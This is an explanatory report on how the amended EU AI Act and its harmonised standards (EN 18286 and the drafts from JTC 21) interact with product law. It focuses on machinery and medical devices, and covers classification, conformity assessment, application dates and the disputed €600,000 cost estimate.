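# European AI standards and sectoral product law: machinery and medical devices

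## How EU product law uses standards, and where the AI Act fits in

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its heaviest duties apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Many of these systems are part of products, such as lifts, machines and medical devices, that have their own EU laws. Both the Act and the product laws set general goals and leave the technical detail to European standards. For AI, those standards come from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC), whose members are the national standards organisations of 34 countries. A company that puts AI into a product may therefore have to deal with two laws and two sets of standards. An amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July 2026, changed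 how the Act interacts with product laws and treats machinery and medical devices differently.

### From legal requirement to cited standard

EU product laws start with essential requirements, which are binding goals for safety or protection that don't prescribe how to meet them. For instance, Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. To fill such gaps, the European Commission, the EU's executive, sends the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request, a formal decision under Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 that names the subjects and sets a deadline. The two organisations may decline the request, but if they accept, a technical committee starts drafting.

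A European standard that CEN or CENELEC writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law is called a harmonised standard. Experts join the drafting committee through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the AI committee's meetings as counsellors and observers but do not take part in drafting, according to the Commission's questions and answers on AI standards. The committee sends its draft to the national members for enquiry, a round of comments and voting, and a second, formal vote normally follows.

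Each harmonised standard has an annex, known as Annex Z (ZA in CEN standards, ZZ in CENELEC standards), with a table that lists the legal requirements and the clauses that cover each one. CEN-CENELEC's *Checklist* for drafters calls for a separate annex for every law that a standard supports. It also bars clauses that require assessment by the manufacturer, a customer or an outside body, because the law determines who assesses a product.

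The Commission then compares the finished standard with the law. If the standard satisfies the requirements it aims to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. This step, called citation, gives the standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. Authorities must presume that a product that follows the cited standard meets the law, and they bear the burden of proving otherwise. Under the Commission's *OJEU citation EC checklist*, the presumption extends only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, and an authority can rebut it. The Commission's description of manufacturers who rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant", in a reply to the European Ombudsman, is therefore too broad.

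Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider (the Act's word for the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) may meet the requirements in other ways. It must then choose its own test methods and thresholds and defend them, and under Annex IV of the Act it must describe in detail the solutions it adopted. The Commission can also write common specifications, which substitute for missing standards and carry the same presumption of conformity.

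Some product laws let a manufacturer that has applied harmonised standards assess its own product without a notified body, the independent organisation that otherwise checks products before sale. If the product has high-risk AI, the amended Article 43(3) of the Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI system.

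Because documents written by private committees carry so much legal weight, there have been demands for openness. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in the disclosure of harmonised standards, which companies ordinarily have to buy. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, pressed the Commission to make the drafting of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission has also proposed a new regulation to replace the current legal basis, Regulation No 1025/2012. Adach (2026) welcomed the plan on behalf of the advocacy group OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

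### When AI in a product is high-risk

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and that law must require a third-party conformity assessment of the product. The second condition does not mean that every such product must go through a notified body. Recital 20 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the July 2026 amendment, makes clear that manufacturers can still choose a procedure based on harmonised standards where the product law allows it. Article 6(2) and Annex III separately cover uses such as hiring and law enforcement.

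Parliament and Council judged the original definition of "safety component" too unclear and feared that it would make too many systems high-risk. Under the new definition, a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. It fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose, which the provider determines, is to prevent or mitigate such risks.

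Three new paragraphs in Article 6 clarify which AI systems count as high-risk under Article 6(1). Paragraph 1a excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Paragraph 1b overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. Under paragraph 1c, products that need third-party assessment only because of other risks, such as interference with radio spectrum, do not meet the second condition of Article 6(1).

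Software that adjusts a conveyor's speed to raise output falls under the exclusion on the basis of its stated purpose. But if a fault could throw a load at a worker, paragraph 1b makes the software a safety component, whatever purpose the provider states in the manual. Providers therefore control only the part of the test that depends on stated purpose. Paragraph 1b mentions health and safety but omits the words "persons or property", so it is uncertain whether an optimisation function counts as a safety component when its failure could damage only goods.

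High-risk systems have to meet Articles 9 to 15, and their providers have to meet Article 17. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from a law firm, shows them with the 2026 changes. In outline:

- Article 9, risk management: find, evaluate and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life.
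- Article 10, data: train, validate and test the system on data sets that meet quality criteria, and check them for bias.
- Article 11, technical documentation: draw up a file that demonstrates compliance, and keep it up to date.
- Article 12, record-keeping: build the system so that it logs events automatically.
- Article 13, transparency: give the organisations that use the system clear instructions and information on its limits.
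- Article 14, human oversight: design the system so that people can monitor it effectively and intervene.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: reach an appropriate level of each and hold it.
- Article 17, quality management: run a documented system of procedures and responsibilities that keeps the provider compliant.

Whether these articles apply directly depends on which section of Annex I lists the product's law. Section A includes laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment and medical devices. For high-risk AI in these products, the Act's full requirements apply alongside the product law. The provider has the system assessed through the product law's procedure, which is extended to cover the AI requirements.

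Section B lists laws on, among other things, cars, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment, and since the 2026 amendment also machinery. For high-risk AI in these products only a few provisions of the Act apply:

- Article 6(1), the classification rule;
- Article 60a, a new article on testing in real-world conditions;
- Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend the sectoral laws so that the Commission takes the AI requirements into account when it makes detailed rules under them;
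- Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments known as regulatory sandboxes, but only once the sectoral law has taken in the requirements for high-risk AI.

A car maker will therefore meet the substance of Articles 9 to 15 only as far as vehicle law repeats it.

### JTC 21 and its ten subjects

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint technical committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, with a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024 the two organisations reported significant delays. The Commission answered with a fresh decision, C(2025) 3871, which repealed the 2023 request and brought it into line with the final text of the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects:

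1. risk management systems
2. governance and quality of datasets
3. record-keeping through logging
4. transparency and information for users
5. human oversight
6. accuracy
7. robustness
8. cybersecurity
9. quality management, including monitoring after sale
10. conformity assessment

Nine of the ten subjects correspond to Articles 9, 10, 12 to 15 and 17 of the Act, and the tenth supports Article 43. Article 11, on technical documentation, has no subject of its own. All ten are horizontal, meaning they concern AI systems in general, whatever the product.

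The new deadline was 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks after the decision. CEN and CENELEC missed it, as they had missed the first. The Commission itself called the matters technically complex and novel. It had also limited the use of international standards, the obvious way to save time, by letting JTC 21 adopt only those compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, did not meet this condition because its goals and definitions differ from those of Article 17, so JTC 21 had to write a new standard.

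### The stage of each standard

That new text, EN 18286:2026 on quality management for providers of AI systems, was the first to be finished and the first harmonised standard to be cited for the AI Act ("EN" marks an adopted European standard and "prEN" a draft). JTC 21 issued its enquiry draft in October 2025, and the vote on formal approval closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *EN 18286* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and that the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October 2026.

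The legal coverage of EN 18286 is narrow. Annex ZA sets out its exact extent, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* singles out only Article 17 of the AI Act. A provider that follows the standard has support for the way it runs its organisation, but still lacks a cited standard on whether its data are good enough or its system is accurate enough.

It is also not entirely clear whether the presumption of conformity covers Article 17. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) of the Act applies the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15), but Article 17 is in Section 3. The 2026 amendment did not change Article 40(1), but it added a passage to Article 40(2) that refers to a "presumption of conformity with the requirements or obligations" in both sections. Together with the Commission's decision to cite EN 18286, this suggests that the institutions regard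 Article 17 as covered, although Article 40(1) would be clearer if it stated this explicitly.

The other standards are less advanced. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, lists all of them as still in development. JTC 21 sent the risk management standard, prEN 18228 (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026), to the national members for enquiry in May 2026. Slovenia's standards body issued two more drafts on 1 July. One is prEN 18229-1, the first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its title now mentions only "Logging", although the earlier plan was for it to cover transparency and human oversight too. The other is the cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026). The standards on accuracy and robustness, datasets, and bias were also still unfinished in October.

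EN 18286 took a year to go from enquiry draft to citation. At the same pace, the risk-management standard would be cited around May 2027. The 2025 request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may well have to extend or replace it. To save time, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed in October 2025 that AI standards due in the last quarter of 2026 could skip the separate formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive, according to a summary in the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

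### Application dates and the late standards

Under the original Act, the rules for high-risk AI would have applied from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products. The 2026 amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Parliament and Council's reasons included the late standards, the slow appointment of national authorities and the lack of other guidance.

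The Commission proposed making the start date of the high-risk rules depend on whether standards and other support tools were available, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The final law sets fixed dates instead. It requires the Commission to have the support measures ready in good time, but if the standards are late again, the obligations will still apply and providers will have to prove compliance by their own means.

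A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date may sell more units without new certification until it significantly changes the design of the AI system. The system must then comply in full.

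## How AI standards and sectoral standards are coordinated

The manufacturer of a Section A product that contains high-risk AI has to comply with both the product law and the AI Act, and separate committees write the standards for each law. Several provisions of the Act are meant to keep the two sets of requirements from repeating or contradicting each other. Most of them only make it easier to comply with both, but Article 2(13), added in 2026, lets the Commission reduce what the Act requires.

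### One set of procedures for both laws

Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) of the AI Act let companies build AI checks into their existing procedures. Article 8(2) covers how the Act interacts with sectoral law in general, Article 9(10) covers risk management, and Article 17(3) covers quality management. According to recital 37 of the European Union's 2026 amendment to the Act, companies can use these articles to add an assessment of AI-specific risks to their existing risk and quality management systems.

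For example, a lift manufacturer may already have a risk file that covers doors closing on passengers. If it installs an AI system that detects people in the doorway, it can add the new hazards, such as poor detection of wheelchair users, to the same file rather than set up a second risk management process. But Article 9 still applies in full, so the manufacturer has to do any work it requires that the lift rules don't.

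It is not yet clear how much of an existing file or audit can count for both laws. The Commission must publish guidelines on the three articles by 1 August 2027, a year before the high-risk rules start to apply to products. It must pay particular attention to smaller companies and the sectors most affected. The guidelines will cover only Section A laws and can explain the Act's requirements but not waive them.

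### Fewer duties where the product law is equivalent

Under Article 2(13), the Commission can limit how far Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply to high-risk AI in Section A products. The product law must protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the requirement being limited, and the limitation must not lower the Act's overall level of protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts, which are binding rules that Parliament or Council can block. The acts must specify the AI systems, the requirements and the conditions.

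Equivalence depends on the requirements in the product law itself, so a sectoral standard that goes beyond its law may not be enough to show it. Some articles will also be harder to limit than others. Product laws that deal mainly with physical safety have many requirements comparable to those in Article 9 on risk management, but probably few comparable to the bias checks in Article 10.

Parliament and Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend the period by another three. If the Commission adopts an act on the last permitted day and Parliament and Council use the full extended period, companies will have only about six months between the act's entry into force and 2 August 2028. Many will have to start preparing for the full AI Act before they know which parts apply to them.

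Article 42(3) provides a separate cybersecurity shortcut for AI systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements. A system that meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law counts as compliant with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the legislators repeated it in the AI Act to make it more visible. The rule does not cover accuracy and robustness, the other subjects of Article 15.

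### Consistent standards and joint deliverables

Article 40(2) requires standards written for the AI Act to be consistent with the sectoral standards for products listed in Annex I. The European Commission repeated this requirement in its 2025 standardisation request and applied it to both existing and future sectoral standards. However, the request binds only those writing the AI standards, so if a sectoral committee later revises a standard in a way that conflicts with JTC 21's work, the request does not oblige that committee to change its revision.

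The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to ask the European standards organisations, "without undue delay", for deliverables that help companies comply with the AI Act and their product law together. This requirement applies to both sections of Annex I, so it includes machinery. The 2025 request cannot serve this purpose as it stands, because it supports only the AI Act and expires on 28 February 2027.

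Recital 21 describes the joint deliverables as based on standards that the Commission has already cited for each law. By October 2026, the only AI standard that had been cited was EN 18286, which covers quality management, so that was the only subject ready for joint treatment. The deliverables do not have to be harmonised standards. A technical report could explain how to combine two standards, but it would not give a presumption of conformity.

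### Contacts between the committees

JTC 21's work overlaps with that of at least four other committees. CEN/TC 114 writes standards on the safety of machinery, and JTC 13 works on cybersecurity. For medical devices, CEN-CENELEC JTC 3 deals with quality management and other general matters, while CENELEC's TC 62 deals with electrical equipment.

Committees like these normally coordinate through liaisons. One committee appoints a representative who follows the other's drafts and reports back. If two committees need to write something together, they can set up a joint working group. The representative can point out a conflict but cannot block a draft, since the national members vote on it.

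In its request, the Commission sets consistency as a goal and leaves the method to CEN and CENELEC, but it tells them to seek cooperation with ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, on matters such as cybersecurity and testing. The request names none of the four committees above and does not list contacts with sectoral committees among the subjects of the quarterly progress reports.

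The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 contains some indirect evidence of coordination. Part of the draft appears on the standard's catalogue page, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft takes its definition of "risk control" from ISO/IEC Guide 63, a guide for people who write medical device standards, and its definition of "hazard" from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a general guide on safety. The drafters clearly knew the sectoral vocabulary, but shared definitions don't show whether the committees met or settled any conflicts.

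Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI. They found that only a small fraction of the providers were active in writing AI standards, and that the smaller companies were the least involved. They also say that competing global and sector-specific needs, among other factors, complicated JTC 21's work. They recommend, among other measures, building industry-specific expert networks at EU level.

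### EN 18286 and the planned overview report

The draft of EN 18286 does not require a provider to run a separate quality management system for AI. Its introduction gives the example of medical device manufacturers, who commonly follow ISO 13485, the sector's international quality management standard. The draft recommends that they incorporate the AI requirements into their existing processes.

The draft also allows sectoral standards as evidence. A provider can show compliance with the AI Act's essential requirements through cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solutions, alone or in combination. One example in the draft is a maker of fall detectors that relies on a solution developed in-house after a detailed risk assessment. But a sectoral standard gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only if the Commission has cited it for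 that Act.

Annex B covers how the draft interacts with other harmonised standards and how a provider selects among them. It is informative, so it adds no requirements. Two further annexes match the draft's clauses with those of ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, and ISO/IEC 42001. No annex does this for ISO 13485, although the draft uses it as its example. A medical device company that used the draft would have to work out the correspondence itself.

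JTC 21 is also preparing a technical report, TR 18347, to explain how its standards fit together. BSI's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* states that the Commission had asked for this and that the committee chose a technical report because it could write one quickly. The report will list the standards, collect their agreed scopes and show which ones a company may need to apply together. In August 2026 it was still a draft, listed in CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*.

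TR 18347 will contain no requirements or guidance and will not give a presumption of conformity. Its scope covers how JTC 21's standards relate to each other and to the Act, but does not mention sectoral standards. It should help a lift manufacturer see how the AI standards on risk and data depend on each other, but probably not how either relates to the standards for lifts.

### Where the two sets of standards can clash

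The most common problem is likely to be documenting the same task twice. Draft EN 18286 has clauses on suppliers, design changes, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. A manufacturer with a sectoral quality system will often have procedures for all of these already. Article 17(3) of the AI Act allows it to merge the two sets of procedures, but someone still has to compare EN 18286 with the sectoral standard clause by clause and fill the gaps.

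The same term can also have different meanings in different contexts. In ISO 9001, "quality" includes customer expectations, whereas in the draft of EN 18286 it means compliance with regulatory requirements. Engineers use "validation" to mean confirming that a product suits its intended purpose, while AI developers use a validation data set to tune and compare models during development. The drafters added a note to distinguish the two meanings. The Commission also had to clarify "accuracy", which in its request means an AI system's ability to perform its task and not only statistical accuracy.

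Under the request, a standard whose definitions differ from the AI Act's must point out the difference in its foreword and in Annex Z, and the Act's definition prevails. This settles conflicts between a standard and the Act, but it doesn't help a manufacturer whose sectoral standard uses the same word in another sense for another law.

A more substantial difference is that the draft of EN 18286 counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, along with injury and damage to property or the environment. Harm can be psychological, societal or economic. To judge how severe a harm to fundamental rights is, a provider has to consider, among other things, how many people it affects, whether it can be undone and whether children are at risk. A safety engineer used to estimating the chance of a crushed hand may have no method for assessing such harm.

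Different notions of harm lead to different tests of acceptable risk. The draft defines risk control as keeping risks within "specified levels", but the definition does not set those levels. Suppose the lift's detection system almost never lets a door hit anyone, but most of its rare failures involve wheelchair users. The overall injury rate could be acceptable under a safety standard while the unequal distribution of injuries remains a problem under the AI Act. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, propose that horizontal standards would define the process and sectoral profiles would set thresholds and acceptance criteria. The Commission's request leaves room for this by allowing specifications for particular sectors.

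Finally, standards change at different times. The draft of EN 18286 takes its definitions of harm, risk and severity from prEN 18228, the risk management standard, which is also unfinished. If JTC 21 changes those definitions before it completes prEN 18228, its two standards could define the same terms differently. The same can happen with sectoral standards, and a joint deliverable built on two standards will need revision whenever either changes.

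### Self-assessment and the coverage trap

Missing AI standards can also affect who checks a product. Under Article 43(3)'s condition for self-assessment, a manufacturer that follows every standard for its sector could still need a notified body because one AI standard is missing.

EN 18286, the quality management standard and the only standard cited by October 2026, falls far short of this condition, which concerns the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, not Article 17. It might help cover Article 11, on technical documentation, because the Commission asked for that article to be covered mainly through the quality management standard. Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15 would still have no cited standard.

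Under the Act, high-risk AI does not in itself force a manufacturer to use a notified body, but this is of little practical help until the set of standards is complete. ZVEI, the industry association for Germany's electrical and digital industry, criticised this effect in April 2026, before the amendment. In its *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026), it argued that forced third-party checks would cause bottlenecks and raise costs without necessarily making products safer.

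The problem will arise only if the gaps remain on 2 August 2028. The Commission could fill them with common specifications, but Kilian and colleagues explain that it may do so only under certain conditions. One of these, that CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadline, has been met. But the Commission cannot adopt common specifications if it expects to cite a harmonised standard in the time that adopting them would take. A separate arrangement lets machinery manufacturers rely temporarily on AI Act standards under machinery law.

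### Does the AI Act duplicate product law?

In recital 37 of the amendment, the legislators say that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it. The Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, weak robustness and lack of transparency. Yet the amendment also contains many measures against duplication. Recital 21 mentions repeated testing, documentation, reporting and conformity assessment, and in recital 42 the legislators accept that the Act and machinery law might overlap.

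These statements are compatible if the two laws require different protections but similar evidence. Product laws often have an equivalent to a risk file or an incident-reporting procedure, but many have no equivalent to a bias check. The dispute is therefore largely about whether companies can use one set of documents for both laws in practice, which will depend on the guidelines and on how notified bodies apply them.

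Interviews with companies support both sides. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), an interview-based white paper, found that companies struggled most with overlapping EU laws, including those on machinery and medical devices. Some healthcare companies interviewed by Kilian and colleagues had trouble reconciling the AI Act with medical device law, despite their long experience with certification. Others thought this experience made the Act easier for them than for companies in unregulated sectors.

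Industry associations wanted to remove the overlap by moving every law in Section A to Section B. DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026), which defended the plan, listed the certification industry, civil society groups, trade unions and parts of the Commission among the plan's opponents. Agence Europe's *EU27 define their ‘red lines’ for negotiations with European Parliament* reported that several member states were also strongly against it. In the end, only machinery moved to Section B.

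### The €600,000 estimate

DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association whose members include 120 large corporations and 43 national associations. On 7 May 2026, the day after the political deal on the amendment, it said in *AI omnibus* (2026) that the change for machinery would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in "duplicative" costs in the first year.

Two months earlier, DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) had used the same figure, €600,000, for the initial cost of complying with the AI Act, including staff and certification. The statement compared it with a lower figure of up to €319,000, which it attributed to the Commission's original impact assessment. By May the association was describing the whole €600,000 as duplication and as a saving, even though machinery law is due to include corresponding AI requirements.

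Both documents cite the study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel as the basis for the €600,000 figure. A footnote to the March statement lists about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, more than €200,000 for external certification, and 10–20% of management's time. The footnote does not show how these add up to €600,000. Staff and certification come to about €300,000, and adding the Commission's €319,000 would give about €619,000. If DIGITALEUROPE did the sum this way, it may have counted some costs twice.

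The study's certification cost is one medical technology company's estimate, and its staff cost is what AI providers expected to pay. Kilian and colleagues call the staff cost and the management time a significant burden for a startup with fewer than 20 employees. In their own summary, they put compliance costs at €100,000 to €300,000 a year. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI website that appears to draw on the same study, gives about €200,000 a year as the starting point for smaller companies. The authors have ties to industry. Kilian runs CertifAI, an AI testing company, and sits on the board of the German AI Association, Ebel works at CertifAI, and Jäck works for the General Catalyst Institute.

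The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* gives the estimate as €320,000 to €600,000 for a company with 50 workers, and Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* attributes that range to DIGITALEUROPE.

CEPS, a think tank that helped write the cost study behind the Commission's impact assessment, estimated in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. It noted that only companies without an existing system would pay the full amount. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out of the impact assessment because they believed that most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system.

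Many manufacturers of regulated products already have a quality system, so they do not start from nothing. The duplicated cost for such a manufacturer is the extra cost of the AI Act minus the cost of work on risks that its product law does not cover. None of these estimates isolates that amount. The €600,000 is at best a rough upper figure for the total first-year cost to a company with little in place.

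## Machinery: AI rules moved into the sectoral law

The 2026 amendment moved only the machinery law from Section A to Section B, where the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly. Machinery law will set the AI rules for machine makers instead. Some of those rules already exist and apply from 20 January 2027. The Commission must add the rest in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028.

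### What the Machinery Regulation requires

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Machinery Regulation, replaces Directive 2006/42/EC on 20 January 2027. Its AI provisions refer to "self-evolving behaviour", a term the regulation does not define.

Annex I lists the products that need stricter checks before sale. Manufacturers of Part A products must always use a notified body. Manufacturers of Part B products may do the assessment themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Manufacturers of machines outside Annex I assess their own products.

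Two of the six entries in Part A concern AI. Entry 5 covers separately sold safety components that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Entry 6 covers machines with a system of this kind built in, and the notified body examines only that system.

The Commission can move a category between the two parts by delegated act. A category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one of four further conditions. Two of these plausibly fit machine learning today: harmonised standards are lacking, and the methods for assessing the risks of new technologies are uncertain. Good standards would therefore weaken the case for compulsory outside checks.

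The essential requirements are in Annex III. Several apply specifically to machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic that can operate with some autonomy:

- Risk assessment: the manufacturer must consider hazards that could arise later from the machine's intended evolution, if they are foreseeable at the time of sale.
- Control systems: the machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times.
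- Records: software-based safety systems must allow the recording of data on their safety decisions, which must remain available for one year.
- Interaction with people: the machine must respond to people appropriately and tell operators in a comprehensible way what it is going to do and why.

Other requirements apply to every machine. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The section on moving parts requires manufacturers to prevent dangerous contact and psychological stress where people and machines share a space or interact. That section does not mention self-evolving behaviour.

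These rules partly overlap with the AI Act's articles on risk management, logging, transparency and robustness. They have no equivalent of Article 10, on the quality of training data, or Article 17, on quality management.

### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

Most machine-learning models in machines learn only during development, and their parameters stay fixed once the machine is in use. Whether such a "frozen" model has self-evolving behaviour is disputed.

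Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it does, because it reads the Regulation as concerned with unpredictable behaviour that comes from learning, whenever the learning took place. A pre-trained neural network that detects anomalies would therefore count. Osborne Clarke (2026), in slides for the machinery industry, disagrees and excludes systems whose training is already complete.

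The narrow reading fits the wording better. The term "self-evolving" would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches" if it covered every trained model, and the rule on risk assessment clearly addresses changes after sale. However, the purpose of the law favours the broad reading, because missing standards and uncertain assessment methods are problems for frozen models too. Intertek has a commercial interest in the broad reading, since it sells AI assurance services.

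There is no official answer yet. An editorial group is writing a guide to the Machinery Regulation, with a subgroup on AI, but the guide will not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do not address frozen models, but they make the question more important. They treat an AI safety component as high-risk if its product is in either part of Annex I, even where the manufacturer may assess the product itself. For a system built into a machine that is otherwise outside Annex I, the meaning of "self-evolving" therefore determines both whether a notified body has to check the system and whether it is high-risk.

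### The machinery standards

In January 2025 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the new Regulation. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) list five areas for new standards and 75 where CEN and CENELEC must revise existing ones. Nearly all the priority work was due by 20 January 2026, and follow-up work is due by 20 January 2034.

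The request, C(2025) 129, calls for both new and revised standards on machines with self-evolving behaviour and on machines whose safety functions depend on machine learning. It has separate entries for autonomous mobile machines and for robots. Another entry covers industrial trucks, including lift trucks and driverless trucks, but does not mention AI.

Machinery committees must take the AI Act's harmonised standards into account and turn them into provisions for particular kinds of machine. This requirement complements the AI standardisation request, which requires consistency only from the people writing the AI standards.

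The European Commission also wants machinery standards to aim for equal performance across the EU's population, regardless of gender, age or height, and to use recent, representative data. For a camera that detects people, this comes close to a bias check. However, the instruction is addressed to the committees and does not directly bind manufacturers.

Machinery standards have three levels. Type A standards define basic concepts for all machines, type B standards cover one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard, and type C standards cover one kind of machine. EN ISO 12100, from 2010, is the type A standard on risk assessment and risk reduction. Its method follows the same order as Annex III: remove the hazard through design, then add protective measures, then inform users of the remaining risks.

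ISO/TR 22100-5, a 2021 technical report, relates this method to machine learning, but following the report gives no presumption of conformity. It is in the reading list of Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation*.

EN ISO 12100 is under revision. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held on 27 April, France objected that the new draft conflicts with the Regulation. The draft would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocking guards are impractical, whereas France reads the Regulation as requiring physical barriers. Participants broadly agreed that the draft needed to be changed to match the Regulation. The outcome could affect AI, since one possible alternative to a guard is a camera that stops a machine when someone approaches.

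At the time of that meeting, the Commission was still preparing its first decision to cite standards under the new Regulation. About 800 harmonised standards supported the old directive, and CEN and CENELEC had submitted 665 analyses of the gaps between existing standards and the Regulation. The Commission plans to cite existing standards again, with restrictions where they do not cover new requirements such as those on AI. For example, a standard for lift trucks could give a presumption of conformity for stability but not for an AI system that controls the brakes.

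CEN and CENELEC gave priority to EN 50742, a standard on protecting safety software and data against corruption, and aimed to publish it in October 2026. This cybersecurity standard supports part of the section on control systems but does not cover how well an AI model performs. There was still no harmonised machinery standard on AI in August 2026, more than six months after the deadline for the priority work, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks.

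### How the 2026 amendment changed the law

The European Union first deleted machinery from Section A and added the Machinery Regulation to Section B. Article 6(1) of the AI Act still determines which AI systems in machinery are high-risk.

The amendment then added a duty to Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must adopt delegated acts that add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III. These have to reflect the relevant parts of:

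- Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which contains the requirements for the AI system itself, from risk management to cybersecurity;
- Article 17, on quality management;
- Article 19, on keeping the logs that the system generates;
- Article 72, on monitoring after sale;
- Article 73, on reporting serious incidents.

The level of protection must be "consistent" with the AI Act. That word, along with "relevant" and "reflected", gives the Commission some freedom to adapt the requirements to machines.

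Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, is not on the list. Among other things, it requires employers to inform workers before using such a system in the workplace. The Machinery Regulation mainly regulates the companies that make and sell machines, so this duty would fit awkwardly there. Unless other legislation imposes it, the move to Section B removes the duty for AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a machine.

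The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028, but the amendment sets no deadline for adopting them. Parliament and Council have two months to object and can extend that period by another two. If the Commission adopted an act at the end of March 2028 and Parliament and Council took all four months, manufacturers would have only days between its entry into force and its application. If the Commission missed the August deadline, the AI Act's requirements would not apply in the meantime.

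Ståhl and Romani reported in August that the Commission had begun work on a delegated act, but that nobody yet knew precisely how it would carry over each requirement (*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, 2026).

### What Article 20(10) can cover

The third change is a temporary rule, Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation. Until the Commission cites machinery standards or adopts common specifications on high-risk AI, manufacturers can use the standards or common specifications that support the AI Act. A high-risk system that complies with them is presumed to conform with the requirements in Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems".

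Annex III will have no requirements written specifically for high-risk AI until the delegated acts apply, so on a strict reading the presumption covers nothing before then. A looser reading could extend it to the existing requirements on self-evolving behaviour. Even then, recital 42 of the amendment limits the rule to standards that "cover the relevant essential requirements", and the only AI standard cited by October 2026 was EN 18286, on quality management. Meeting that standard does not ensure that a truck stays within its permitted movement space.

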